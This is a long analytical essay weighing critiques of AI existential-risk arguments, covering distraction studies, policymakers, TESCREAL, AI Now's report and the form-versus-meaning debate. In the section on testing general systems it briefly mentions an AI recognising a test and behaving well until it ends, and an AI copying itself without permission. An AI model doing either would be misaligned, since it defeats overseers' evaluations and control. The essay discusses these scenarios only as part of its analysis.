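Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the most direct test of whether extinction talk makes the public care less about present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants recruited through the survey platform Prolific. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and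 Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance.

They assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as an existential threat, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. They had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

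The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating, compared with no headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harms (1–5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
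| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction talk made people care less about present harms, the last three rows should contain negative numbers, but only one does. That row shows a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger Study 3. In Study 1, the existential-risk headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause immediate harms. Across all groups in Study 3, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and roughly as serious if they happened.

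This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which people who read about extinction stop worrying about bias and job losses. It is weaker evidence about attention, because a participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten but have time to read about only one. The researchers also measured the effect of a handful of headlines, not of months of coverage. Hoes was suitably careful in the University of Zurich announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

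Research by campaigners points the same way. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when the message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. They say that campaigns built around extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. If so, such campaigns can hardly have drawn the public's attention away from everything else, although they may have wasted some of the campaigners' attention.

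In a 2023 analysis that Swoboda and colleagues rely on, Erich Grunewald examined what people did rather than what they said in a survey. Grunewald works in AI governance and places himself closer to the safety side. He compared Google searches before and after the surge of interest in existential risk that spring. Searches for AI Now, algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose, searches for Gebru rose slightly, and searches for Bender fell slightly. Several critics also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

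Grunewald then tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of growing interest in AI generally. For most topics he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Interest in existential risk seemed to reduce searches about copyright and increase searches for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, both by about 0.3 standard deviations. His calculation assumes that no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search, which he admits is unrealistic. A film, a lawsuit or a new chatbot could easily have affected both. The simple before-and-after figures are more useful, and they show no collapse of interest in present harms.

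### Policymakers

The claim that extinction talk distracts is more plausible for politicians than for newspaper readers, because politicians' time is scarcer than readers' concern. Existential risk certainly reached politicians. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the 2023 *Nature* editorial against doomsday talk, notes that it came up at the White House, in Downing Street and in the European Parliament before the British government held its AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

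The summit is the critics' best example. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with threats to democracy, civil rights and fairness. Its organisers said that other international and domestic bodies were better placed to handle present harms. Grunewald counted the summit as weak evidence of distraction, but thought President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days earlier, was stronger evidence against it. The order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

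Swoboda and colleagues checked the claims in the formal version of the distraction argument one by one against public events. They collected no new data on policymakers. On the claim that extinction talk increases hype and investment, they point out that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, and consider the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation. They accept that technology executives are prominent in policy debates, but attribute this to the power and resources executives already had. Against the claim that companies steer discussion toward the future, they mention that Google withdrew an image generator in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate pictures.

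Their main evidence about legislation is from California, where in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but allow that there could be some trade-offs. For instance, a regulator worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, which might do nothing about existential risk.

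Some of this is convincing, particularly the point about investment. The California example is less convincing, because legislators still spent time on the bill even though it was vetoed. Their conclusion also does not independently confirm Grunewald's, since they cite his comparison to support it.

A committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not divert policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. However, the committee would not rule out a catastrophe.

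Newer studies look at what policymakers discuss. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, compared the risks in reports by AI committees in 18 US states with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue based on 65 research documents. All but one of the state reports were from 2023 or later. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 61% of the state reports. AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones appeared in 48% of the research documents but in none of the state reports.

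These committees neglected some of the critics' concerns, but not in favour of rogue AI. Only 16% of the reports mentioned the concentration of power, against 41% of the research documents, and the figures for environmental harm were similar. The reports discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and the committees consulted many people from industry. In New Jersey, 19 of 35 outside participants came from companies. Thakur works at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Humanity AI grantee, so this evidence does not come only from people sympathetic to AI safety.

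The US Senate gave more attention to existential risk. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. At one, the three witnesses were Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, all of whom have warned of catastrophic risks. Two others were about journalism and election deepfakes.

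Leach, who is sympathetic to the critics of AI companies, does think that the senators sidelined present harms. But she attributes this to industry witnesses, who promoted the beliefs that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must stay ahead of China. The belief that nobody can stop AI also worked against the pause. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". On this account, beliefs promoted by the industry hurt both supporters of the pause and critics of present harms. Leach identified themes in the testimony but did not time them, so her study can't show how much time each subject received.

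Legislators do discuss job losses, another of the critics' concerns. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examines debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments and finds that displacement and lost income make up 53% of what members say about threats. Because the study covers only debates about work, it cannot show whether talk of extinction took time away from job losses.

### Research money

If extinction talk had drained money from research on present harms, the critics' own institutions should have lost funding. Grunewald checked grants from Ford and MacArthur and found no sign of this in 2023. In August, five months after the pause letter, Ford renewed its support for DAIR and gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Grunewald conceded that foundations can take months to approve a grant, so these might have been decided before the letter. This concern is weaker now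 because Ford and MacArthur have continued to support both DAIR and AI Now.

Alarm about extinction could still have slowed the growth of funding for present-harms research. But most of the new money for AI safety came from donors such as Coefficient Giving, who would probably not have given it to DAIR or AI Now. The alarm may even have helped present-harms researchers raise funds. The ten foundations announced their $200 million on the day the British summit opened. The timing doesn't prove that the alarm led to the funding, but it fits competition for influence better than competition for a fixed amount of money.

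### What surveys cannot measure

The critics' best reply is that most of the harm would happen where a survey cannot detect it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi have weakened the simple claim about individuals, but says their result leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A lobbyist may influence policy without changing the public's mind, by meeting a minister, supplying an expert for a hearing or drafting a clause, and someone concerned with welfare software or warehouse surveillance may then lose that opportunity.

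People worried about existential risk have had the means to draw attention away from AI's present harms. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which criticizes the risk argument, says the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million, more than all ten Humanity AI foundations have pledged together. It also cites the British summit and SB 1047, which passed California's legislature before Newsom vetoed it. These examples show influence, but they don't yet show that concern about extinction displaced work on present harms, because California also passed its deepfake laws that year, and nobody knows what the legislature would have done with the hours it spent on SB 1047.

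Lobbying records, ministers' diaries and committee timetables could help settle the matter, especially if someone compared legislatures where existential risk became a major subject with similar ones where it did not. None of the studies above does this. For now, the claim about policymakers is plausible for particular events, most of all the British summit, but there is little evidence that it generally explains why governments have done so little about present harms.

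## The TESCREAL paper and the argument from ideological roots

When the DAIR authors criticized the pause letter's ties to longtermism, Timnit Gebru was already working on a much longer critique. She and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published it in April 2024 as *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in the online journal *First Monday*. They argue that the goal of building AGI grew out of twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. TESCREAL is Torres's acronym for seven movements that, in their view, connect eugenics to the goal of building AGI.

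Ford and MacArthur were giving general support to Gebru's institute, DAIR, in this period, and DAIR calls the TESCREAL paper "our paper" on a web page titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*. None of the grants described earlier went to Torres, and who paid for Torres's share of the work is unclear. Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) places Torres at an ethics centre at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, but that article appeared a year after the paper.

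### Seven movements and the race to build AGI

Gebru and Torres ask which ideologies are driving the race to build AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports that they drew on the writings of leading figures in the movement to build AGI, investigative journalism about projects and the financial ties between organisations, and histories of eugenics, transhumanism and related subjects.

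The table gives a short definition of each movement and a connection to AI that Torres draws in a later defence of the acronym, *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*

| Movement | Central idea | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to transcend human limits, perhaps as a new species | The other six movements emerged from its modern form |
| Extropianism | A libertarian transhumanism, founded by Max More | Eliezer Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil took part |
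| Singularitarianism | Superhuman machine intelligence will arrive fairly soon and transform the world | A conference that Yudkowsky and Kurzweil founded with the investor Peter Thiel helped DeepMind get its first funding |
| Cosmism (modern) | Intelligence should spread through space in new forms | Its founder, Ben Goertzel, popularised the term "AGI" |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better | Yudkowsky founded this community too |
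| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good | Dario Amodei of Anthropic was an early member |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are a leading moral priority | Elon Musk called it "a close match for my philosophy" |

Torres argues that a full explanation of the race to build superintelligence must mention all seven ideologies. The personal connections are real, and several involve founders of leading AI companies. But an idea can be part of the race's history without being what keeps it going. A year before the paper appeared, Gebru and the other DAIR authors had attributed the race toward larger models to the profit motive. Both explanations could be right, since believers may found a company and ordinary investors may then fund its growth for reasons that the founders' manifestos do little to explain.

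The philosopher Seth Lazar has called the TESCREAL account "highly polemical" and said that it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres challenges Lazar to explain the race to build AGI without the seven ideologies. The challenge doesn't answer his criticism, because all seven could have mattered even if Gebru and Torres left out other important influences.

### Four features that the movements share

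Gebru and Torres group the movements together because they share origins and members. They distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and declined in the 1970s. Its supporters wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer or none. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation. Because twentieth-century eugenicists developed the early ideas of transhumanism, Gebru and Torres trace all seven movements back to the first wave. They add that many people, including Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, belong to more than one of the movements.

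The movements also share what Gebru and Torres call an eschatology, a set of beliefs about humanity's final fate. In this view, an AGI with the right values would solve every problem, and one with the wrong values would bring doom. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres observe that prominent people who warn of extinction also think the possible benefits make AGI worth building.

The charge of discriminatory attitudes is the most serious of the four. Gebru and Torres quote offensive statements by leading figures and point to support for Charles Murray, a political scientist whom critics accuse of scientific racism for his writing on race and intelligence. They also trace the movements' preoccupation with IQ to the first eugenicists. They call these attitudes "pervasive" in the TESCREAL community. Quotations can show what leaders think, but supporting a claim about thousands of members takes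 something like a survey, which their three kinds of source do not include.

The last feature the ideologies share is influence. Gebru and Torres name eight current or former billionaires who subscribe to the ideologies or their vision of the future, and say the eight have together put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. The group includes Jaan Tallinn, who funds research on existential risk, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks slowing AI down would lead to deaths.

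### From eugenics to the risk argument

The paper mainly criticizes the goal of building AGI, not the argument that AGI could cause a catastrophe. On existential risk, Gebru and Torres chiefly object that talk of safety lets companies present themselves as humanity's protectors while "creating unsafe products, centralizing power, and evading accountability". Like other political objections, this leaves open whether the warnings are true.

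However, readers can easily take the history as a reason to disbelieve the warnings. To support that conclusion, the argument would have to run roughly as follows:

1. The people who developed the risk argument belonged to movements that descend from eugenics.
2. Those movements still have the eugenicists' prejudices, along with hopes of utopia and fears of apocalypse.
3. These attitudes, and not evidence, explain why members believe that AI could cause an existential catastrophe.
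4. A belief that people hold for such reasons deserves no trust.
5. Nobody should therefore accept the risk argument.

The claim about who developed the argument is partly right. Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to shape it, and both have been transhumanists. But Torres, in the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, dates the movement to the early 1990s, and the worry is older. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early statement of the alignment problem in *Science* in 1960. He warned that if people set a fast machine to work on a purpose and have no way to interfere once it has started, they had better be sure it is the purpose they really want.

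The second claim matters less than it appears to. Contempt for some groups of people is a reason to distrust someone's plans for society, but it doesn't obviously lead anyone to expect machines to resist being switched off. The preoccupation with IQ is more relevant. Someone who thinks of intelligence as a single quantity that ranks everybody may assume too quickly that a machine with more of it would dominate people, as people dominate chimpanzees. That would be a fair criticism of some accounts of superintelligence, but not of Carlsmith's, because an APS system only has to be better than people at some tasks that bring power.

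Everything then depends on the third claim, that the movements' attitudes explain the belief and evidence does not.

### When a belief's origins count against it

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief false, or an argument for it bad, because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he arrived at the ring structure of benzene after a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of how benzene behaves, regardless of the daydream.

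A belief's origins do count as evidence, however, when they show that people would hold it whether or not it were true. Someone who learns that a thermometer has been stuck at 20 degrees for years should stop relying on it, even though the room may be at 20 degrees.

Suppose a community would raise an alarm with a probability of 90% if a danger were real and 30% if it were not. Hearing the alarm should triple a listener's odds that the danger is real. If the community's ideology gives it a 90% chance of raising the alarm in either case, the alarm should not change the odds. Even a completely successful argument from origins can therefore remove the believers' testimony from the evidence, but it can't show that the danger is unreal.

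Gebru and Torres's best evidence that the movements would have believed in AI catastrophe, whatever the arguments for it, is the movements' eschatology. People who expect history to end in either paradise or ruin may find a story about ruin persuasive before they have examined it, and the story makes their own work seem enormously important. Carlsmith's admission that the people he talks to are heavily selected for concern about AI supports the same suspicion. It is reasonable to discount such a community's testimony somewhat.

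Disagreements within the TESCREAL bundle are evidence against the idea that ideology determines people's views on AI risk. Ozy Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* compares Yudkowsky with Andreessen, both of whom Gebru and Torres count as TESCREALists. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause because he expects AGI built with current knowledge to wipe out humanity. Andreessen expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history. Torres regards the quarrel between "doomers" and "accelerationists" as the narcissism of small differences, since the two camps want nearly the same future. But the more alike their ideologies are, the less those ideologies can explain why only one camp expects extinction.

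An earlier article by Torres, Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, has the same problem. Torres uses the acronym to explain both why investors are putting billions of dollars into AI and why the Future of Life Institute called for a pause. Shared beliefs may explain why both groups think AI is so important, but they don't explain why the groups want opposite things done about it.

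Transhumanist hopes could also bias people toward optimism, since someone who longs for a superintelligence that will make them immortal has a strong motive to believe that it will be safe. People outside the movements find the premises plausible too. The superforecasters thought Carlsmith's alignment premise more likely than he did. However, they doubted disempowerment much more than he did, as one would expect if insiders exaggerate the later steps.

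Ideology probably has the most influence on Carlsmith's final premise, that losing control to AI would be an existential catastrophe. The only significant difference Torres finds between Yudkowsky and Gil Verdon, a leading accelerationist, is that Yudkowsky wants superintelligent AI to adopt human values, while Verdon does not care whether it does, so long as it is conscious and spreads through space. They disagree about what is worth preserving, and a person's hopes for the far future directly affect their view on that. But most people would regard their own permanent disempowerment as a disaster even if they had no view about space.

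The TESCREAL paper therefore gives readers a reason to be wary of taking these movements' word about existential risk. But it does not show that they would have believed the risk argument regardless of the evidence, or identify a false premise in it.

Critics can apply the same method to Gebru and Torres. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces their rhetoric to twentieth-century disputes about determinism and Christian beliefs in a coming golden age. Even if that history is accurate, it has no bearing on whether Gebru and Torres are right about Silicon Valley.

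### A system that nobody can test

Gebru and Torres also make a technical argument, which would stand even if their history of eugenics were wrong. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, they contrast systems with specific applications, which engineers can evaluate by standard methods, with "undefined systems like 'AGI'", which nobody can properly test for safety. Written out, the argument has four steps:

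1. To test a system for safety, engineers must know what it is supposed to do and under what conditions it will operate.
2. AGI is supposed to do any task, under any conditions.
3. Nobody can therefore specify the tests that an AGI would have to pass.
4. Nobody can therefore establish that an AGI is safe.

Developers of software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays can specify which patients and scanners it is for and how many infections it may miss. They can then test it on a representative sample of X-rays and compare its errors with that limit. If they designed it only for adults and it fails on a child's X-ray, they know that someone used it outside its intended conditions. Developers of a general assistant have no such specification. A user might ask it to recommend a dose of medicine, draft a contract or plan how to run a factory, so there is no obvious population of tasks to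 sample and no single definition of failure.

The word "undefined" can be misleading here, because the testing problem comes from the system's generality and would remain even if everybody agreed on a definition. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which explains the paper for a general audience, emphasizes that nobody agrees on what AGI is. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition is clear enough to argue about, but it leaves the system's tasks almost completely open.

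Gebru and Torres also apply the argument to existing AI. They say that the attempt to build AGI has already produced "unscoped and thus unsafe" systems, meaning systems with no defined range of uses. They argue that very large training datasets add to the danger because developers are less likely to document or understand them. A reader can accept this part of the argument without believing that AGI is coming.

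The requirement in step 1 is a little too strict. Some safety properties don't depend on the task. For instance, a system should never copy itself to another computer without permission, and engineers can test for that without listing every job the system might do. They can also test a general system for one particular use and forbid all others. These methods make testing possible but not complete, because a system may behave well in a million trials and badly in a situation nobody thought to try, and users often ignore restrictions.

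A lack of proof that a system is safe also doesn't prove that it is unsafe. Engineers sensibly deal with this uncertainty by putting the burden of proof on the builder. A regulator can likewise keep an untested drug off the market without believing that it is poisonous. The argument works well as a rule for deciding what to build, but it doesn't establish how likely harm is or what kind of harm to expect.

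With those limits, the argument supports the view that building AGI is dangerous. Carlsmith was hopeful partly because ordinary testing would expose many faults before deployment. If nobody can design adequate tests for a general system, there is less reason for that hope, and his alignment premise becomes more likely. If a reader therefore raises the probability of that premise from 40% to 60% and leaves the other five unchanged, the overall probability rises from about 5% to about 7.7%.

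The reasons for worry are still different. Gebru and Torres are concerned that developers cannot write the right tests, which would be a problem even if the system had no goals. People who accept the risk argument are also concerned that a system with strategic awareness could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Better tests might solve the problem that Gebru and Torres describe without solving this one.

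Some people who work on AGI safety already accept much of the testing argument. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* draws on its author's experience at an engineering firm, where people had to know exactly what a component should do in every situation they cared about. It then discusses an AGI told to found and run an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did, and concludes there is "no way" anyone could specify in advance what the AGI should do in each situation.

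Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. If developers did this, Carlsmith's incentives premise would be less likely to be true and the risk would fall. Later researchers have argued against general systems on broader grounds. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Gebru and Torres among those who dispute the motives, values and scientific standing of claims about AGI.

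### Replies to the label

Brennan's reply in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, is mostly about Torres, who has written more on the subject than Gebru. Brennan does not discuss the testing argument, and grants that the label has a use. A newcomer to Silicon Valley may need to be told that people on opposite sides of the AI debate both expect the future to become very strange very soon and think that minds descended from humanity should spread to the stars. Brennan compares this to how a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about a great deal, both believe in elections and free speech.

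Brennan argues that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist may be convinced that advanced AI is dangerous without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan adds that almost no one worries about AI because of a tiny chance of saving trillions of future people. Most who worry expect dangerous systems well before 2100.

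Brennan therefore holds that the real disagreement "is about factual matters". Someone who thinks AI might drive humanity extinct within 30 years will worry more about AI, and someone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. Longtermism would give both of them a reason to take climate change more seriously, since the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that it causes extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan is right about the risk argument but less convincing about the whole quarrel, and later says that the disagreement is "entirely and exclusively about what the utopia ought to look like". Much of the essay attacks Torres's hostility to economic growth and new technology, which is no more relevant to the history of AGI than Bostrom's transhumanism is to the alignment problem.

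James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh object from the left. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), they say that the acronym turns separate and sometimes incompatible philosophies into the creed of a Silicon Valley elite. They share some of the criticism of that elite. But they argue that each philosophy also has a progressive wing, and that condemning all of them discourages the left from thinking about future technology at all. They were still making the case in November 2025, when they appeared on the podcast episode Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025)

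"Conspiracy theory" is too strong a term for the claim that people who knew, worked with and cited one another also influenced one another. The objection about variety is better. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), which is also critical of how people talk about AGI, warns that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. If transhumanism has egalitarian branches, descent from eugenics does not by itself show that a movement kept the eugenicists' prejudices, and Gebru and Torres have to show that separately for each movement.

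Torres replies that Hughes and Sennesh wrote before either Gebru or Torres had published anything on the subject, and relied on a handful of social media posts. Torres defends TESCREAL as a descriptive claim about which ideologies produced the Silicon Valley worldview, and denies ever having said that all TESCREALists believe the same things. But Torres admits that people who hear the word as a term of abuse are not entirely wrong, because Gebru and Torres introduced it to describe people they consider deeply problematic and dangerous.

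Some of Torres's own claims are still very broad. "Nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist," Torres writes, without citing a survey. In the *Truthdig* article, Torres defined a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies. Torres now requires a belief that people ought to create a posthuman species, but says that Gebru may not share this interpretation. Under the newer definition, a person who fears losing control of AI and wants humans to remain as they are can accept all of Carlsmith's premises without being a TESCREAList.

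## AI Now's 2025 report and the claim that general AI is an industry myth

Gebru and Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to an ideology, while the AI Now Institute, another Ford and MacArthur grantee, attributes the idea's current prominence to marketing. In June 2025 the institute published *Artificial Power*, a report on the wealth and political influence of the largest AI companies. The first chapter, *AI's False Gods* (2025), opens with a section called "The AGI Mythology". There the institute gives several reasons to doubt that AGI is near, then asks who gains from the attention to AGI, a question it calls "more urgent".

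### The case that AGI is not near

AI Now first argues that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has no agreed definition. The term dates from 1997, when it distinguished a broad kind of machine intelligence from "expert systems", programs that applied explicit rules in a narrow field. OpenAI and other companies revived it in the 2010s. Dario Amodei now describes it as a data centre full of geniuses. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define it as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits, a threshold a company could reach by selling enough ordinary chatbots.

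AI Now also criticizes the evidence that AI companies offer. The companies point to tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, but these consist of clear questions with fixed answers, and AI Now considers them poor proxies for curing cancer or dealing with climate change. It cites Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, who says that developers are testing for obedient students and not for the ability to challenge training data. This is a fair criticism of the tests. AI Now's broader description of the available metrics as "narrow, vague, and self-serving" has weaker support, since its footnote cites a news story about a prediction by Elon Musk.

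AI Now then reports that most AI researchers doubt that current methods will produce AGI. It also raises an objection it considers more fundamental, citing Emily Bender and the political scientist Henry Farrell. On this view, large models can only reflect, compress or remix what people have already made, so they will never be intelligent in the way that humans or even bumblebees are.

Carlsmith's argument does not depend on a definition of AGI, so only the researchers' doubts and the claim about creation are relevant to it. A poor test leaves a system's abilities unknown, so it gives no reason to think they are small.

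### What the researchers were asked

AI Now takes its figures on researchers' opinions from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. AAAI (2025) surveyed its wider community to accompany a report on the future of the field, which 24 experienced researchers prepared between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Two thirds of the 475 respondents were academics, and about a fifth were students.

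The first figure, 76%, is accurate. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) also reports that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. AI Now attributes this to a survey of nearly 500 researchers, but the percentage probably describes fewer people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered on reasoning, 36% on public perceptions of AI, and 31% on robots and other embodied systems. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% refers to roughly 150 to 260 people who chose that topic. *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the AAAI report's chapter on hype, warns readers to keep this kind of self-selection in mind.

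AI Now is less careful with the second figure. It says that 84% of respondents called the neural networks behind large models "insufficient to achieve AGI". According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), those respondents thought relying *solely* on neural networks was insufficient. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* also says that AAAI asked about neural networks alone.

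The missing word matters because the 84% would include a respondent who expected a neural network combined with symbolic AI (software that follows explicit logical rules) to reach AGI within a year. Many respondents did have such combinations in mind. Among those who answered the question about reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning.

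Researchers can also expect AGI while doubting that scaling will produce it. O'Donovan's team surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in mid-2024, with a response rate of 7.6%. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in what appears to be the same survey, 51% thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed; the question did not specify a date.

O'Donovan and colleagues also emphasise that only 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what one thing most worried them about AI. Another 4% named alignment and control, while the most common answer, malicious use, drew about 11%. They offer this as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks. But the question asked only for each researcher's top worry, and someone who put the chance of extinction at 5% might still worry more about fraud. The result supports the objection that existential risk should not be the priority, but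 it is little evidence about whether the risk is real.

### Form without meaning

The claim that language models only remix text has a serious argument behind it. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argue that training on form alone cannot, even in principle, teach a system meaning. They were responding to people who said that the language models of the time understood what they read.

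Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. In a lecture, Bender (2024) repeats a working definition of meaning as the relationship between linguistic form and something external to language. Formally, let E be the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, the things people want to get across. Meaning is then a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i), and understanding an expression e means recovering the intent i that goes with it. A body of text contains a huge number of expressions and shows which ones tend to occur together, but it contains no intents. The argument is that a learner that sees only expressions cannot work out which intents go with them.

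Their best-known illustration involves an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the signals and starts answering one islander in place of the other. Small talk goes well because the octopus has observed a lot of it. Then a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, and nothing in the old messages helps it answer.

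The argument is older than DAIR. It reappeared in 2021 in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, where Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. The paper gives Gebru's affiliation as the organisation Black in AI, because DAIR did not exist until that December. DAIR's grants therefore cannot explain the argument's origin, although they may have helped it reach more people.

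Critics have mostly disputed the inference that a model cannot match words to intents because the intents are missing from its training text. People choose words because of what they want to say, so the patterns in text carry traces of the world. The word "lemon" turns up near "yellow" and "sour" because lemons are yellow and sour. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers evidence that these traces are extensive. A language model represents words as points in a mathematical space, and a vision model does the same with images. A linear transformation can closely align the two spaces, even though the language model has never seen an image. This suggests that text preserves much of the structure of the things people write about. It is weaker evidence that the model can link each word to the thing it refers to.

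*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) questions whether anyone can say in advance what a learner could never get from language. It also objects that an octopus lonely enough to join a conversation must already know something about communication. Still, it agrees with Bender and Koller that no language model can carry out instructions in the world by itself. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) studies formal languages and finds that a learner can recover which expressions are equivalent if each one always has the same value, but that this may be impossible when the value depends on context.

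The risk argument does not require machines to understand anything in Bender and Koller's sense. A system that broke into a power company's computers would be dangerous whether or not it had recovered anyone's communicative intent. But the octopus story also contains a prediction, which Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, describes as the claim that complicated queries would necessarily reveal the octopus's shallow understanding. Guerzhoy takes the octopus to stand for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The prediction does challenge a premise of the risk argument, because a system that fails whenever something new comes up could hardly outperform the best human scientists or hackers.

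The prediction is also easier to test than the claim about understanding, because it concerns whether the octopus's advice would have stopped the bear. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) finds that the octopus test has severe drawbacks as a measure of understanding, similar to those of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. A critic can always say that a successful octopus was only imitating.

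In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, presented this view of language models to a general audience. They call the models machines that extrude synthetic text, and they treat those who fear superintelligence and those who promise it as believers in the same story. This comparison is a political objection, but its technical support is the claim about form and meaning, so it shares that claim's problems.

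### A narrower case against AGI as a goal

The definitional complaint is stronger, especially as *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* presents it. Its sixteen authors include Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society, along with Margaret Mitchell and Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had both criticised the pause letter. They argue that AGI is a bad goal for a scientific field because it worsens six problems, which they call traps. They do not claim that AGI is impossible, and they deliberately give no definition of their own.

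Some of the traps come directly from vagueness. Researchers who all say they are working toward AGI may believe they agree when they don't. The paper lists eight meanings of the word "general", including that a system does many tasks, that it copes with data it has not seen, and that its performance surprises people. If researchers don't say which meaning they intend, no experiment can count against their claim, and they can decide afterwards that almost any good result was progress toward AGI.

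Others are about who chooses the goal. OpenAI's public definition of general AI refers to economically valuable work, which makes a commercial judgment look like a technical one. Researchers may also settle on a goal because of luck or incentives. For decades they neglected deep learning for reasons that turned out to be wrong, and the paper warns that a field that puts most of its computing power into one idea may repeat the mistake. It recommends pursuing many specific goals and having users, affected communities and other disciplines help choose them.

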